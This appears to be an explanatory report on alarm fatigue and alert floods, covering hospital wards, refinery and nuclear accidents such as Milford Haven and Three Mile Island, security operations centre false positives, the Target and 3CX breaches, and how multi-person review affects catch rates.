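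Distrusting an alarm system can be reasonable and still be dangerous. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine sailor whose cybersecurity display mixes signs of a break-in with printer notices and alerts that will never clear. They argue that it is rational for the sailor to conclude from the display's history that it is noise, but that this conclusion is "catastrophic when the rare true positive arrives". The paper proposes a design but does not test it on sailors. The hospital figures illustrate the same problem. Someone who assumed that every alarm on the children's ward was worthless would have been right 99% of the time but would have missed all 14 alarms that mattered.

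A hospital could test whether nurses have become numb to alarms or are judging them well by comparing how quickly they reach actionable alarms after quiet and noisy periods. If nurses respond more slowly after noisy periods only to alarms that need no action, they are sorting the alarms well. But the ward's 14 actionable alarms came from roughly 100 hours of video, so collecting 100 would take about 700 hours, and many would sound while a nurse was already in the room.

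## Alarm floods in industrial control rooms

In an alarm flood, people can't answer every alarm, even without the delay that distrust can cause. The best-documented floods happened in refineries and power stations, where one operator may run a large part of a plant from a single console. Investigators have reconstructed several of these floods after serious accidents. Those accidents also had other causes, so people may blame the alarms too much.

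### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted an oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire in one unit, and over the next few hours staff shut down most of the others. They kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and other light products. About five hours after the storm, fuel escaping from the cracker exploded. The blast injured 26 people, and repairs cost about £48 million.

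HSE, the British safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. It traced the explosion through four steps:

1. A valve at the outlet of one of the cracker's columns was shut, but the control system showed it as open.
2. Liquid kept flowing into the column until it was full. The pressure opened the relief valves, and liquid poured into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas.
3. The liquid collected in a knock-out drum, a vessel that keeps liquid out of the flare. The refinery had earlier changed how the drum emptied without fully assessing the consequences, and the drum now filled faster than its pumps could drain it.
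4. The drum overflowed into a corroded outlet pipe that was never meant to carry so much liquid. The pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which drifted until something ignited them.

The operators had hours to notice the problem. Human Factors 101, a website by a former HSE inspector, says that for much of that time they received an alarm every two to three seconds. Several operators failed to notice that the drum was filling. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or 25 a minute.

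The priority labels didn't help the operators choose which alarms to handle first. Most of the 2,040 alarms were shown as high priority, though many were purely informative, and nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones.

HSE also criticised the control room's screens, which gave no overview of the process. An operator who could compare the flow into the column with the flow out might have found the blockage without any alarm. HSE concluded that staff should have shut the cracker down instead of struggling to keep it running.

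### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. A gauge also led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

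The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that operators had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that recorded alarms jammed at one point and fell more than two and a half hours behind, so operators could be reading about the start of the accident long after the chance to stop it had passed.

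Even before the accident, so many alarms were lit on the panel on an ordinary day that a new one was hard to spot. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

### How one fault sets off a flood

According to VanCamp (2016) in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, a failed pump can raise three alarms by itself, for the failure, low flow and low outlet pressure. The vessel before the pump then starts to fill and the one after it to empty, which adds a high-level alarm and a low-level alarm. If the pump was sending oil through a heater, an automatic safety system cuts off the heater's fuel to keep it from overheating, which sets off alarms for low fuel pressure, loss of flame and low temperature. One fault has now produced eight alarms, and more may follow as equipment that depends on the heater cools down.

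All eight alarms are accurate, but the last three result from a protective shutdown. Alarm limits are usually set for normal operation, and most systems don't adjust them when the plant changes state. A cold heater therefore counts as abnormal even after the safety system has turned it off. Chattering alarms also add repeats.

Control rooms commonly list alarms in the order they arrive, so in a flood new alarms soon push the early ones off the first page. At the Milford Haven rate of 25 alarms a minute, a page that shows the 20 newest would hold each alarm for 48 seconds.

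The earliest alarm may not reveal the cause. An alarm sounds when a measurement crosses its limit, so an alarm with a tight limit can sound before one with a loose limit that is closer to the fault. Sometimes the fault raises no alarm. At Milford Haven the control system showed the shut valve as open, and at Three Mile Island the panel light suggested the open valve was shut. In both cases the alarms signalled the consequences, and the operators had to work out that an instrument was misleading them.

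### The numerical limits

Milford Haven led HSE to take alarms more seriously and to support new guidance. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published a guide known as EEMUA 191, which set the first widely used limits. The two main standards for process plants, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation (2009) and IEC 62682 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (2014), adopted similar ones. VanCamp lists typical targets drawn from all three, along with action limits that a plant might set for itself:

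| Measure for one operator | Target | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | Over 10 |
| Low-priority share of alarms | About 80% | Under 50% |
| Medium-priority share | About 15% | Over 25% |
| High-priority share | About 5% | Over 15% |

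The target of 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes, is the highest long-term rate described as manageable in the guidance. EEMUA prefers an average of less than one every ten minutes. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, it considers fewer than 10 alarms manageable and 20 to 100 hard to cope with. Above 100, it expects operators to stop using the alarm system. The limits given here come from earlier editions of EEMUA's guide, which is now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024).

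An alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the count for a ten-minute period drops below five. The lower threshold for the end prevents a brief lull from splitting one flood into several. If successive ten-minute periods bring 12, 8, 7, 11 and 4 alarms, the plant has had one flood lasting 40 minutes. Some plants instead count only the periods with more than 10 alarms, which in this case gives 20 minutes of flood. Two plants with the same alarms may therefore report different amounts of time in flood.

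An average alarm rate can hide floods. In an example from VanCamp, a control room averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, within the action limit of 18, but the rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. These figures imply that floods took up about 9% of the time and produced more than half of the alarms.

### What the limits rest on

VanCamp, who sits on the ISA-18.2 committee and works for a control system vendor, says the targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. Most of the experimental evidence came later and concerns the limit for floods.

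Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe one test of that limit. Reising and two other colleagues used video of operators dealing with upsets in realistic simulators. They recorded what the operators did, how often and for how long, and estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds on average. Earlier research on mental workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the available time, so:

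time needed per alarm = 49 seconds ÷ 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds

That allows about 10 alarms in ten minutes, which matches EEMUA's limit. Even without the 20% allowance, the two operators at Milford Haven could have dealt with only about 27 of the last 275 alarms.

In a Louisiana State University study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline at several alarm rates. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, in Chemical Processing, reports that the volunteers were students and that the rates were 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes. The students responded equally fast at every rate up to 10 but significantly more slowly at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority instead of listing them by time reduced the delay. A 2015 journal paper with the same title as Uhack's study recommends no more than one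 alarm a minute, but the students weren't tested at rates between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, so responses could start to slow anywhere in that range.

In the follow-up experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), working operators ran hour-long simulations with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. Two of the researchers wrote in *Chemical Processing* that operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At 15 alarms in ten minutes, one arrives every 40 seconds, so alarms took up just under half of an operator's time. At 30, one arrives every 20 seconds, faster than the operators could handle them, so a queue began to form.

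At the highest rate, the operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. This worked because 80% of the alarms were low priority and only 5% were high, so even 30 alarms in ten minutes included only one or two high-priority ones. The operators at Milford Haven could not prioritize this way because most of their alarms had the same high priority.

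The researchers concluded that the official limits are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. That may be true for an hour in which alarms are the only work. In a real upset, operators also have to adjust the plant, talk to colleagues outside and work out what has gone wrong, which may be why each alarm took about twice as long in the earlier simulator study. Neither experiment lasted anywhere near the five hours of alarms at Milford Haven, and neither tested the long-run limit of one or two alarms every ten minutes, which matters more for whether operators keep paying attention over months.

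### How real plants and ships compare

Reising and Montgomery collected alarm records for 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The average was 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, or about 330 a day. An earlier HSE survey had found an average of about five every ten minutes. About a third of the consoles met EEMUA's target of less than one alarm every ten minutes, and roughly another quarter had between one and two. The records included upsets as well as normal operation, which raised the averages. But the companies taking part said their better consoles were more likely to have records to contribute, so the industry as a whole was probably worse.

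The limit for floods was much harder to meet. Of the 37 consoles, 35 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 30 alarms, and 24 had one with more than 100. Even the two best consoles had periods with 11 to 20 alarms, and they may not have had a serious upset, since most consoles contributed only one or three months of records.

The researchers looked for features that might explain the differences in average rates, such as the number of control valves or alarms that engineers had set up. Few if any of these features were strongly linked to the average on their own. Some of the companies complained that EEMUA's limits don't account for a plant's size or how much of its work is automated.

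Alarm priorities can miss their targets by as much as alarm rates do. In a 2016 dissertation, Hills analysed alarm data from two companies and found that the share of alarms marked high priority averaged five to six times the standard figure. If the standard figure is 5%, that is 25% to 30% of alarms.

Ships have similar problems. Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, surveyed 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships for Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for shipping. The project gathered more than 12 years of alarm logs from the ships. In the report's foreword, Duncan Duffy of Lloyd's Register attributes the problem to the unintended effect of combining many separate alarm requirements on one ship. Each requirement may make sense for the equipment it covers, but the same few officers have to answer all the alarms.

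Operators may ignore alarms even when the average rate is close to the target. On 25 September 1998, explosions at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling* says that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. That is only slightly above the supposedly manageable 288, and close to the average for Reising and Montgomery's consoles. The plant also had severe alarm floods, and during one incident Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. But on an ordinary day operators had four or five minutes between alarms, so their habit of ignoring them looks more like fatigue than overload.

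### When the alarm never sounds

Two other accidents happened because important alarms failed. In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London when the tank's level gauge stuck. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The tank's ordinary high-level alarms depended on that gauge, so they did not sound as the petrol kept rising. A separate switch should have sounded another alarm and stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed for more than 20 minutes before the petrol vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

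The official investigation also found that staff had come to depend on the alarms to control the filling of tanks. They took the absence of an alarm to mean that filling could safely continue, which is true only if the alarm works. The operators at Buncefield received no warning, unlike operators in an alarm flood, who miss warnings they have received.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower. The US Chemical Safety Board found that one high-level alarm sounded during the night and stayed on, but a second, independent one never sounded. The level gauge measured only the bottom of the tower and was miscalibrated. It showed less than 10 feet of liquid, slowly falling, when the real level was about 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into a drum whose high-level alarm also failed.

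The one alarm that sounded at Texas City was unlikely to change anyone's mind. Operators often filled the tower above the alarm's limit during a restart, so they expected to hear it. They considered it a nuisance alarm, even though no other alarm sounded with it. Reducing the number of alarms would not have repaired the other two alarms or corrected the gauge.

### Cause or accompaniment

Floods and accidents often occur together because the same upset produces both. The storm at Milford Haven disrupted the process and set off the alarms, so the records would contain a flood even if the alarms had made no difference to the operators. Investigators also study alarms most closely at plants that have had explosions. Nearly all floods must pass without an explosion, because they are common. Nearly two-thirds of the consoles in Reising and Montgomery's figures had more than 100 alarms in ten minutes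 at least once. VanCamp says that poorly performing systems commonly have peaks above 250, which is about the rate the Milford Haven operators faced at the end.

An alarm flood becomes dangerous when the plant depends on an operator to find a second problem that the automatic systems have missed. The evidence that a flood contributed to an accident is strongest for Milford Haven. The operators there had hours to notice the filling drum and shut the cracker down, but the flood took up the time they needed to do that. In simulator studies, response times rose and queues formed at rates far below 25 alarms a minute, which supports this explanation. However, fewer alarms would not have opened the valve or repaired the corroded pipe. The operators also lacked a useful overview of the plant, and nobody knows how likely they would have been to find the fault with fewer alarms.

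The alarm flood at Three Mile Island probably mattered less. It hid useful information and added to the confusion, but the operators' main mistake was to believe there was too much water in the reactor. A misleading light and gauge supported that belief, and both would have been just as misleading without the alarms.

After Milford Haven, HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor and making the critical ones stand out. It also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm, which applies equally to Buncefield and Texas City. An automatic shutdown can still act when the operator is overwhelmed or the alarm is silent, but only if someone keeps it in working order, and nobody had done that for the switch at Buncefield.

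## False and useless alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) gets useless alerts every day, whereas the worst alarm floods in a refinery each come from a single process upset. The useless alerts arise mostly because ordinary activity can look like an attack. Attackers also try to look like ordinary users, so a SOC can't switch off every rule that harmless activity triggers.

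### How an alert reaches an analyst

A security operations centre (SOC) gathers records from across an organisation's network, including from firewalls (which control traffic in and out), intrusion detection systems (which search that traffic for signs of attack), antivirus programs and server logs. In *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025) show these sources feeding a security information and event management system (SIEM), a central program that collects the records and looks for connections between them. Ndichu and colleagues cite reports of large companies whose SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

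Detection rules determine which events become alerts. A simple rule, called a signature, matches a known pattern, such as text common in one kind of attack. A correlation rule matches a combination of events. For example, a hundred failed logins might come from a backup program with an old password, but if a successful login from a new country and a large download follow, the three events together are much more suspicious than any of them alone.

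Some practitioners call the signal from a single tool an alert and the combined signal from the SIEM an alarm. One SOC might therefore count three alerts where another counts one, which makes published volumes hard to compare.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes a division of work that many SOCs use. Tier 1 analysts watch the queue and briefly investigate each alert. They escalate anything beyond their skill or responsibility to Tier 2 analysts, who work out how far an attack has spread and may block traffic or disable an account. In large organisations, higher tiers also search for intruders that no rule has caught. Some SOCs have no tiers and expect every analyst to handle a case from start to finish.

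An analyst often can't judge an alert without knowing the organisation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that one SOC investigated a large flow of data from a client to another company before learning that the client had recently bought that company. In another SOC, analysts noticed a surge of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team, who didn't know what it was. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

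This knowledge is harder to get in an outsourced SOC, which watches other organisations' networks for a fee. Its analysts see only the records each client agrees to share. In many cases they can only notify the client, who decides what to do.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

"False positive" is the usual security term for a false alarm, but analysts use it more loosely. Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres (SOCs), asking how much they agreed with a series of statements.

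| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| My monitoring tools frequently produce false positives | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| My monitoring tools frequently miss real events | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Current intrusion detection systems are inadequate at detecting attacks | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| People must take part in detecting and first analysing possible attacks | 18 | 0 | 2 |

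Most respondents complained about false positives, but they disagreed on whether the systems that produced them were inadequate. The researchers explored this in interviews with 21 practitioners at seven SOCs, five of them in Britain.

The 99% in the paper's title comes from one of those interviews. A lead analyst estimated that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and said that staff still had to look at them. Estimates in the study varied widely. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

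Several interviewees distinguished false alarms from what one of them called "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. A manager at one outsourced SOC gave the example of rules that detect outdated versions of Java, a widely used software platform. The rules work correctly, but many companies run old versions of Java, so the SOC gets what he called a "massive influx" of alerts.

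The same manager also described a rule that really was poor. It searched web traffic for the words "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data. One client sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off a false attack alert. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack on that client might contain the same words.

These two faults need different remedies. A better rule would check whether "drop table" appeared as part of a database command. The Java alerts are already accurate, so improving accuracy would not stop them. The client would have to update its software, or the SOC would have to stop reporting old versions. If the SOC stopped reporting them, the outdated program would still be a weakness that an attacker could use.

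Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the alerts analysts call false positives are benign triggers. They base this on what interviewees said from experience, because nobody in the study classified a sample of alerts. Records from the US supercomputing centre described earlier offer some support, since about half of the alerts there were benign triggers.

Analysts also complained about alerts that were hard to check. Some vendors keep their detection rules secret and supply only a one-sentence description, so an analyst can't tell why the tool fired. Vendors also write broad rules to cover many versions of an attack, so analysts are unsure what kind of malicious software (malware) they are looking for. As with nurses and air traffic controllers, distrust probably does more harm when alarms take a lot of work to check.

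Outsourcing also produces useless alerts. An engineer at one outsourced SOC said that most analysts are afraid not to report something to a client, so they report a great deal to be safe. A missed attack can damage the SOC's reputation or get it fined, while the client does most of the work of checking a harmless alert. Banks have a similar incentive to file defensive reports.

### Why another study found little concern

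Kokulu and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion three years earlier, after interviewing 18 SOC analysts and managers about all the problems they faced at work. Fifteen said false positives were not a major issue. Only one of the eight analysts and two of the ten managers named a high false-positive rate as a problem. By contrast, 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers who discussed the subject complained that they couldn't see all the devices on their network.

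Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether false positives were frequent, while Kokulu and colleagues asked whether they were a serious problem. An analyst can reasonably think they are frequent but not a serious problem. All of the participants in Kokulu and colleagues' study adjusted their systems by hand when they came across false positives, and one manager said his team was "pretty good" at it. Another said he could eliminate every false positive, but would then miss some real attacks.

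The loose meaning of "false positive" may explain more of the disagreement. Someone who regards the Java alerts as correct won't count them as false positives, however many arrive. Kokulu and colleagues defined a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious. That definition could include many benign triggers, but their participants may have had a narrower meaning in mind. Five participants did complain about floods of irrelevant data from threat intelligence feeds, which are subscriptions to information about current attacks. One said his team received 20 terabytes of this data and was trying to filter out half.

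The studies also covered different kinds of SOC. Only 5 of Kokulu and colleagues' 18 participants worked in outsourced SOCs, compared with 10 of Alahmadi and colleagues' 21. In-house analysts can learn one network well and adjust the rules to suit it. The number of managers in the earlier study is a less likely explanation, because its analysts were no more worried about false positives than its managers.

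Both groups of researchers relied heavily on personal contacts and managers to find participants, so people from struggling SOCs or with strong complaints may have been less likely to take part. Neither study measured how many real attacks analysts dismissed, so the participants who said false positives weren't a major problem may have been handling them well, or may not have known what they had missed.

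### What recent surveys show

Larger surveys from 2026 were paid for by companies that sell remedies. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI that investigates alerts. About 74% of their organisations received more than 50 alerts a day, and over a quarter received more than 500. On average, the organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or resources. Investigations took about 75 minutes on average.

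These figures are hard to reconcile for the busiest organisations. At 75 minutes each, investigating 72% of 500 alerts would take 450 hours a day, or about 56 analysts working eight hours each. Of the 18 people who told Alahmadi and colleagues the size of their team, 14 worked with fewer than 20 analysts. Busy SOCs must either leave far more than 28% of alerts uninvestigated or settle most alerts in much less than 75 minutes.

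In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. This is evidence that skipping alerts sometimes has serious consequences, but it doesn't show how often. An organisation that receives 500 alerts a day and skips 28% of them leaves about 51,000 a year unexamined, and a respondent there could answer yes because of a single incident. Separately, 40% of respondents said their organisation had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because it couldn't investigate the resulting alerts. That figure doesn't separate organisations that disabled rules from those that only considered it.

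The security software company Filigran surveyed 168 security leaders at a London trade show in June 2026. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that 26% said their teams wasted the most time chasing false positives and low-priority alerts, which the survey counted together. This was the most common answer, but almost as many (25%) named checking whether risks were real.

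Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 academic studies of alert-screening software and found that only a small number had evidence from working SOCs. In most of the others, researchers tested the software on public datasets or in simulations. The review's figure for the share of alerts that concern successful attacks in practice comes from the same supercomputing centre, which may not resemble a bank or a shop.

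### Target's missed warnings

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside experts' work, because Target had not finished its own investigation.

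| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers entered Target's network, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| About 28 November | Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | The attackers installed software to send out stolen data, and a detection system made by FireEye raised urgent alerts about the same server |
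| 2–3 December | The attackers updated their software, FireEye's system raised more alerts, and card data began to leave the network |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department told Target about suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware |

Target therefore had an urgent alert about two days before the card data started leaving its network. Its security team in Bangalore received the FireEye alerts and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis, according to *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. The people who received the alerts there misjudged them. Target's spokeswoman said that the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up".

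The public record contains no count of Target's alerts, though many accounts present the company as an example of alert fatigue. Target said only that a "vast number" of technical events took place each week, in a statement quoted by Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*. Those were events in its logs, and most would never have become alerts. The Senate committee's staff wrote that Target's team could have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", but did not say that it was.

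Two outside security experts told Reuters that Target's staff likely faced hundreds of alerts a day. Both had experience with FireEye's products, and one said that teams like Target's were "bombarded with alerts". Their estimate is plausible for a company of that size, but it wasn't based on what they had seen at Target. Kokulu and colleagues say more cautiously that the main SOC took no further action "for unknown reasons".

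There is better evidence that the alert was hard to interpret. It carried the generic label "malware.binary", which gives little information about what the software does. The two experts said that such labels rarely worry security staff for this reason. An analyst might still have noticed that FireEye's system and the antivirus software had both flagged the same server within a few days. A correlation rule could have combined those warnings into one stronger alert.

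False alarms may have contributed to the Target breach in another way. FireEye's system could delete malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. The experts said that most customers also turned it off, because the system sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could interrupt email and web traffic. If Target had the same reason, the risk of false alarms led it to give up a defence that didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

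### 3CX and the warnings about its own software

3CX makes an app for office phone calls. In March 2023, attackers whom researchers linked to North Korea hid malicious code in the app, and customers installed it as a routine update. The company had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users, according to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023).

Antivirus companies were detecting the attack on 3CX's app by 22 March, according to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*. That day a customer posted on 3CX's forum that security software from SentinelOne was flagging the app. SentinelOne's software blocked the infected program for about a week, TechTarget reported, while forum moderators told customers to contact SentinelOne. One customer suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne itself. A company representative replied that there were too many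 antivirus providers to call them all, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. The company took the threat seriously only after the security firm CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 March.

In the 3CX case, there is direct evidence that earlier warnings affected the response. Nick Galea, the company's chief executive, said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security products flagged the app "quite frequently" and that "we didn't take it that seriously". He gave no number, and he was describing past warnings that the company believed were false rather than a flood of alerts that week. He also said this after the breach was public, when he had reason to make the mistake look understandable.

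Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* points out that in the same week Microsoft's security software wrongly classified many links to Zoom, the video-calling service, as malicious. The comment suggests that the resulting flood of alerts could have led security teams to ignore valid warnings from Microsoft's software. The flood of false alarms did happen, but nothing connects it with 3CX's decision.

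Galea denied that the company had ignored the alerts. In Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he says staff checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines. None of them flagged it, and a second check a few days later gave the same result.

That check was weaker than it looked, because antivirus engines often fail to recognise new malware. Suppose that only 1% of warnings about the app were real, and that VirusTotal gave a clean result for 95% of harmless files and 80% of newly made malware. A clean result would then reduce the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 0.8%. A second scan with the same engines adds some evidence if their makers have updated them, but the second result isn't independent of the first.

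3CX would have learned more by calling SentinelOne, which knew what its software had detected. A call would have taken little effort compared with the harm from infecting customers around the world, so it was worth making even if nearly all earlier warnings had been false. Given its experience, it was reasonable for 3CX to distrust the warning and put less effort into checking it, but not to skip the most useful check.

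### Burnout and turnover

Useless alerts can also wear analysts down. Alahmadi and colleagues call the effect of tedious checking "alarm burnout" and warn that it can desensitise analysts. One interviewee called false positives the tedious part of the job. In Kokulu and colleagues' study, one manager named burnout as a problem, and another described analysts who lacked motivation and constantly needed something new because the tasks were so repetitive.

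The best-known research on the subject puts more emphasis on management. Sundaramurthy and colleagues studied SOCs as anthropologists would, by observing the people who work in them. Their 2015 paper, *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, proposes a model of burnout. Alahmadi and colleagues summarise the model as attributing burnout to managerial problems, such as how SOCs assess analysts' performance. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets (records of individual cases) they close.

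Judging analysts by how many tickets they close rewards them for dismissing alerts quickly. An analyst who spends 75 minutes on each alert can close six in an eight-hour day, while one who spends five minutes can close 96. A wrongly dismissed attack still counts as a closed ticket. Time spent improving a rule lowers an analyst's total, even if it would save colleagues hundreds of alerts. In Kokulu and colleagues' study, half of the analysts thought their SOC's performance measures were ineffective, but only 10% of the managers did.

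Later surveys show widespread strain without establishing its cause. Security Boulevard's *Security Operations Center (SOC) Performance Falling Short* (2021) describes a survey of more than 1,000 security professionals by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. More than 70% of SOC staff rated the "pain" of their work at least seven out of ten. Yet more than 60% of respondents named conflict and poor cooperation between departments as a primary barrier to success, and fewer alerts wouldn't fix that. Giarimpampa and colleagues cite a figure of 78% for SOC staff who work overtime because of a growing workload, but not all of that work comes from false alerts.

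None of these studies followed analysts over time to see whether those with more useless alerts were more likely to leave. If they are, a SOC loses their knowledge of the network as well as their labour. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts recognise harmless alerts largely through this knowledge, which they build up over time. A replacement would take longer over each alert at first, which would reduce the team's review capacity. Hiring one can also be slow, especially in SOCs that serve governments, where analysts may need a security clearance before they can see the client's network diagrams.

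## When several people must review or approve

A single tired or inexperienced analyst can dismiss a real attack, so organisations often require two or more people to review an important alarm or approve a risky action. The aim may be to catch mistakes or to stop one dishonest person from acting alone. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). Hospitals have both aims when they require two nurses to check a dose of morphine, because the second nurse may spot a wrong dose and also makes the drug harder to steal.

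A second person can deter theft just by being in the room, but to catch a mistake, they have to examine the evidence and be willing to disagree with the first person.

### What extra reviews do to capacity

A team that can do 1,600 reviews a day can handle 1,600 alarms if each needs one review, but only 533 if each needs three. In the earlier example, the less sensitive monitor raised 1,007 alarms a day, 7 of them real. With three reviews per alarm, the team would reach about half of the alarms, including an average of 3.7 of the 7 real ones.

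Suppose each reviewer recognises half of the real alarms, and a real alarm is caught if any one of them recognises it. Giving 533 alarms three reviews each would catch about 3.2 real ones, while reviewing every alarm once and using the remaining time for second reviews would catch about 4.5. The first reviewer has a 50% chance of recognising a real alarm, but the second adds only 25 percentage points and the third 12.5. Reading unread alarms is therefore a better use of time than getting third opinions on others, unless triage can pick out the alarms that most need a third opinion.

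Unlike an unread alarm, which is missed, a request that nobody approves usually waits, so a shortage of approvers causes delay. Delay can also do harm. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, cite evidence that double-checking can hurt patients by delaying critical medicines.

### How many bad requests three reviewers catch

Suppose three people review each request and any one of them can block it. If each has the same chance of noticing a bad request, and they notice or miss it independently, then:

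share of bad requests caught = 1 − (1 − chance that one reviewer notices)³

If each of the three reviewers notices half of the bad requests, one in eight gets past all of them, so together they catch 87.5%. If fatigue lowers each reviewer's chance of noticing a bad request to 20%, together they catch 49%. The table compares this rule with some alternatives. Its last column assumes that each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of harmless requests.

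| Arrangement | Bad requests caught if each reviewer notices 50% | Bad requests caught if each reviewer notices 20% | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, one objection blocks | 87.5% | 49% | 14% |
| Three reviewers, two objections needed | 50% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers who always notice or miss together | 50% | 20% | 5% |

Three tired reviewers catch slightly fewer bad requests than one alert reviewer. Requiring three reviews also triples the work, so unless the organisation hires more people, the rule may tire reviewers enough to cancel its benefit.

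If two approvals out of three are enough to pass a request, it takes two objections to block one. This rule rarely blocks harmless requests, but tired reviewers who use it catch only half as many bad ones as a single tired reviewer would. Letting any three of six people approve is riskier still, because four have to refuse before a request fails. Even if all six review every request and each notices half of the bad ones, together they block only 34% of the bad requests. A requester who is turned down by one approver can also ask another.

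The bottom row describes three reviewers who all rely on the same misleading summary. If the summary leads them all to notice a problem or all to miss it, they catch no more than one reviewer would. Most real groups probably fall somewhere between this and full independence. If the summary determines the outcome for half of the bad requests and the reviewers judge the rest independently, three alert reviewers catch about 69%. If the summary hides the danger completely, no number of reviewers will catch it.

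### Whether sharing a job makes people less careful

These calculations assume that people try as hard in a group as they do alone. Social loafing is the tendency to try less hard in a group. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. In groups of three they made more than twice as many errors as when they worked alone. If a reviewer working alone catches half of the bad requests, and sharing the job lowers each reviewer's rate to 29%, two reviewers together catch no more than one working alone.

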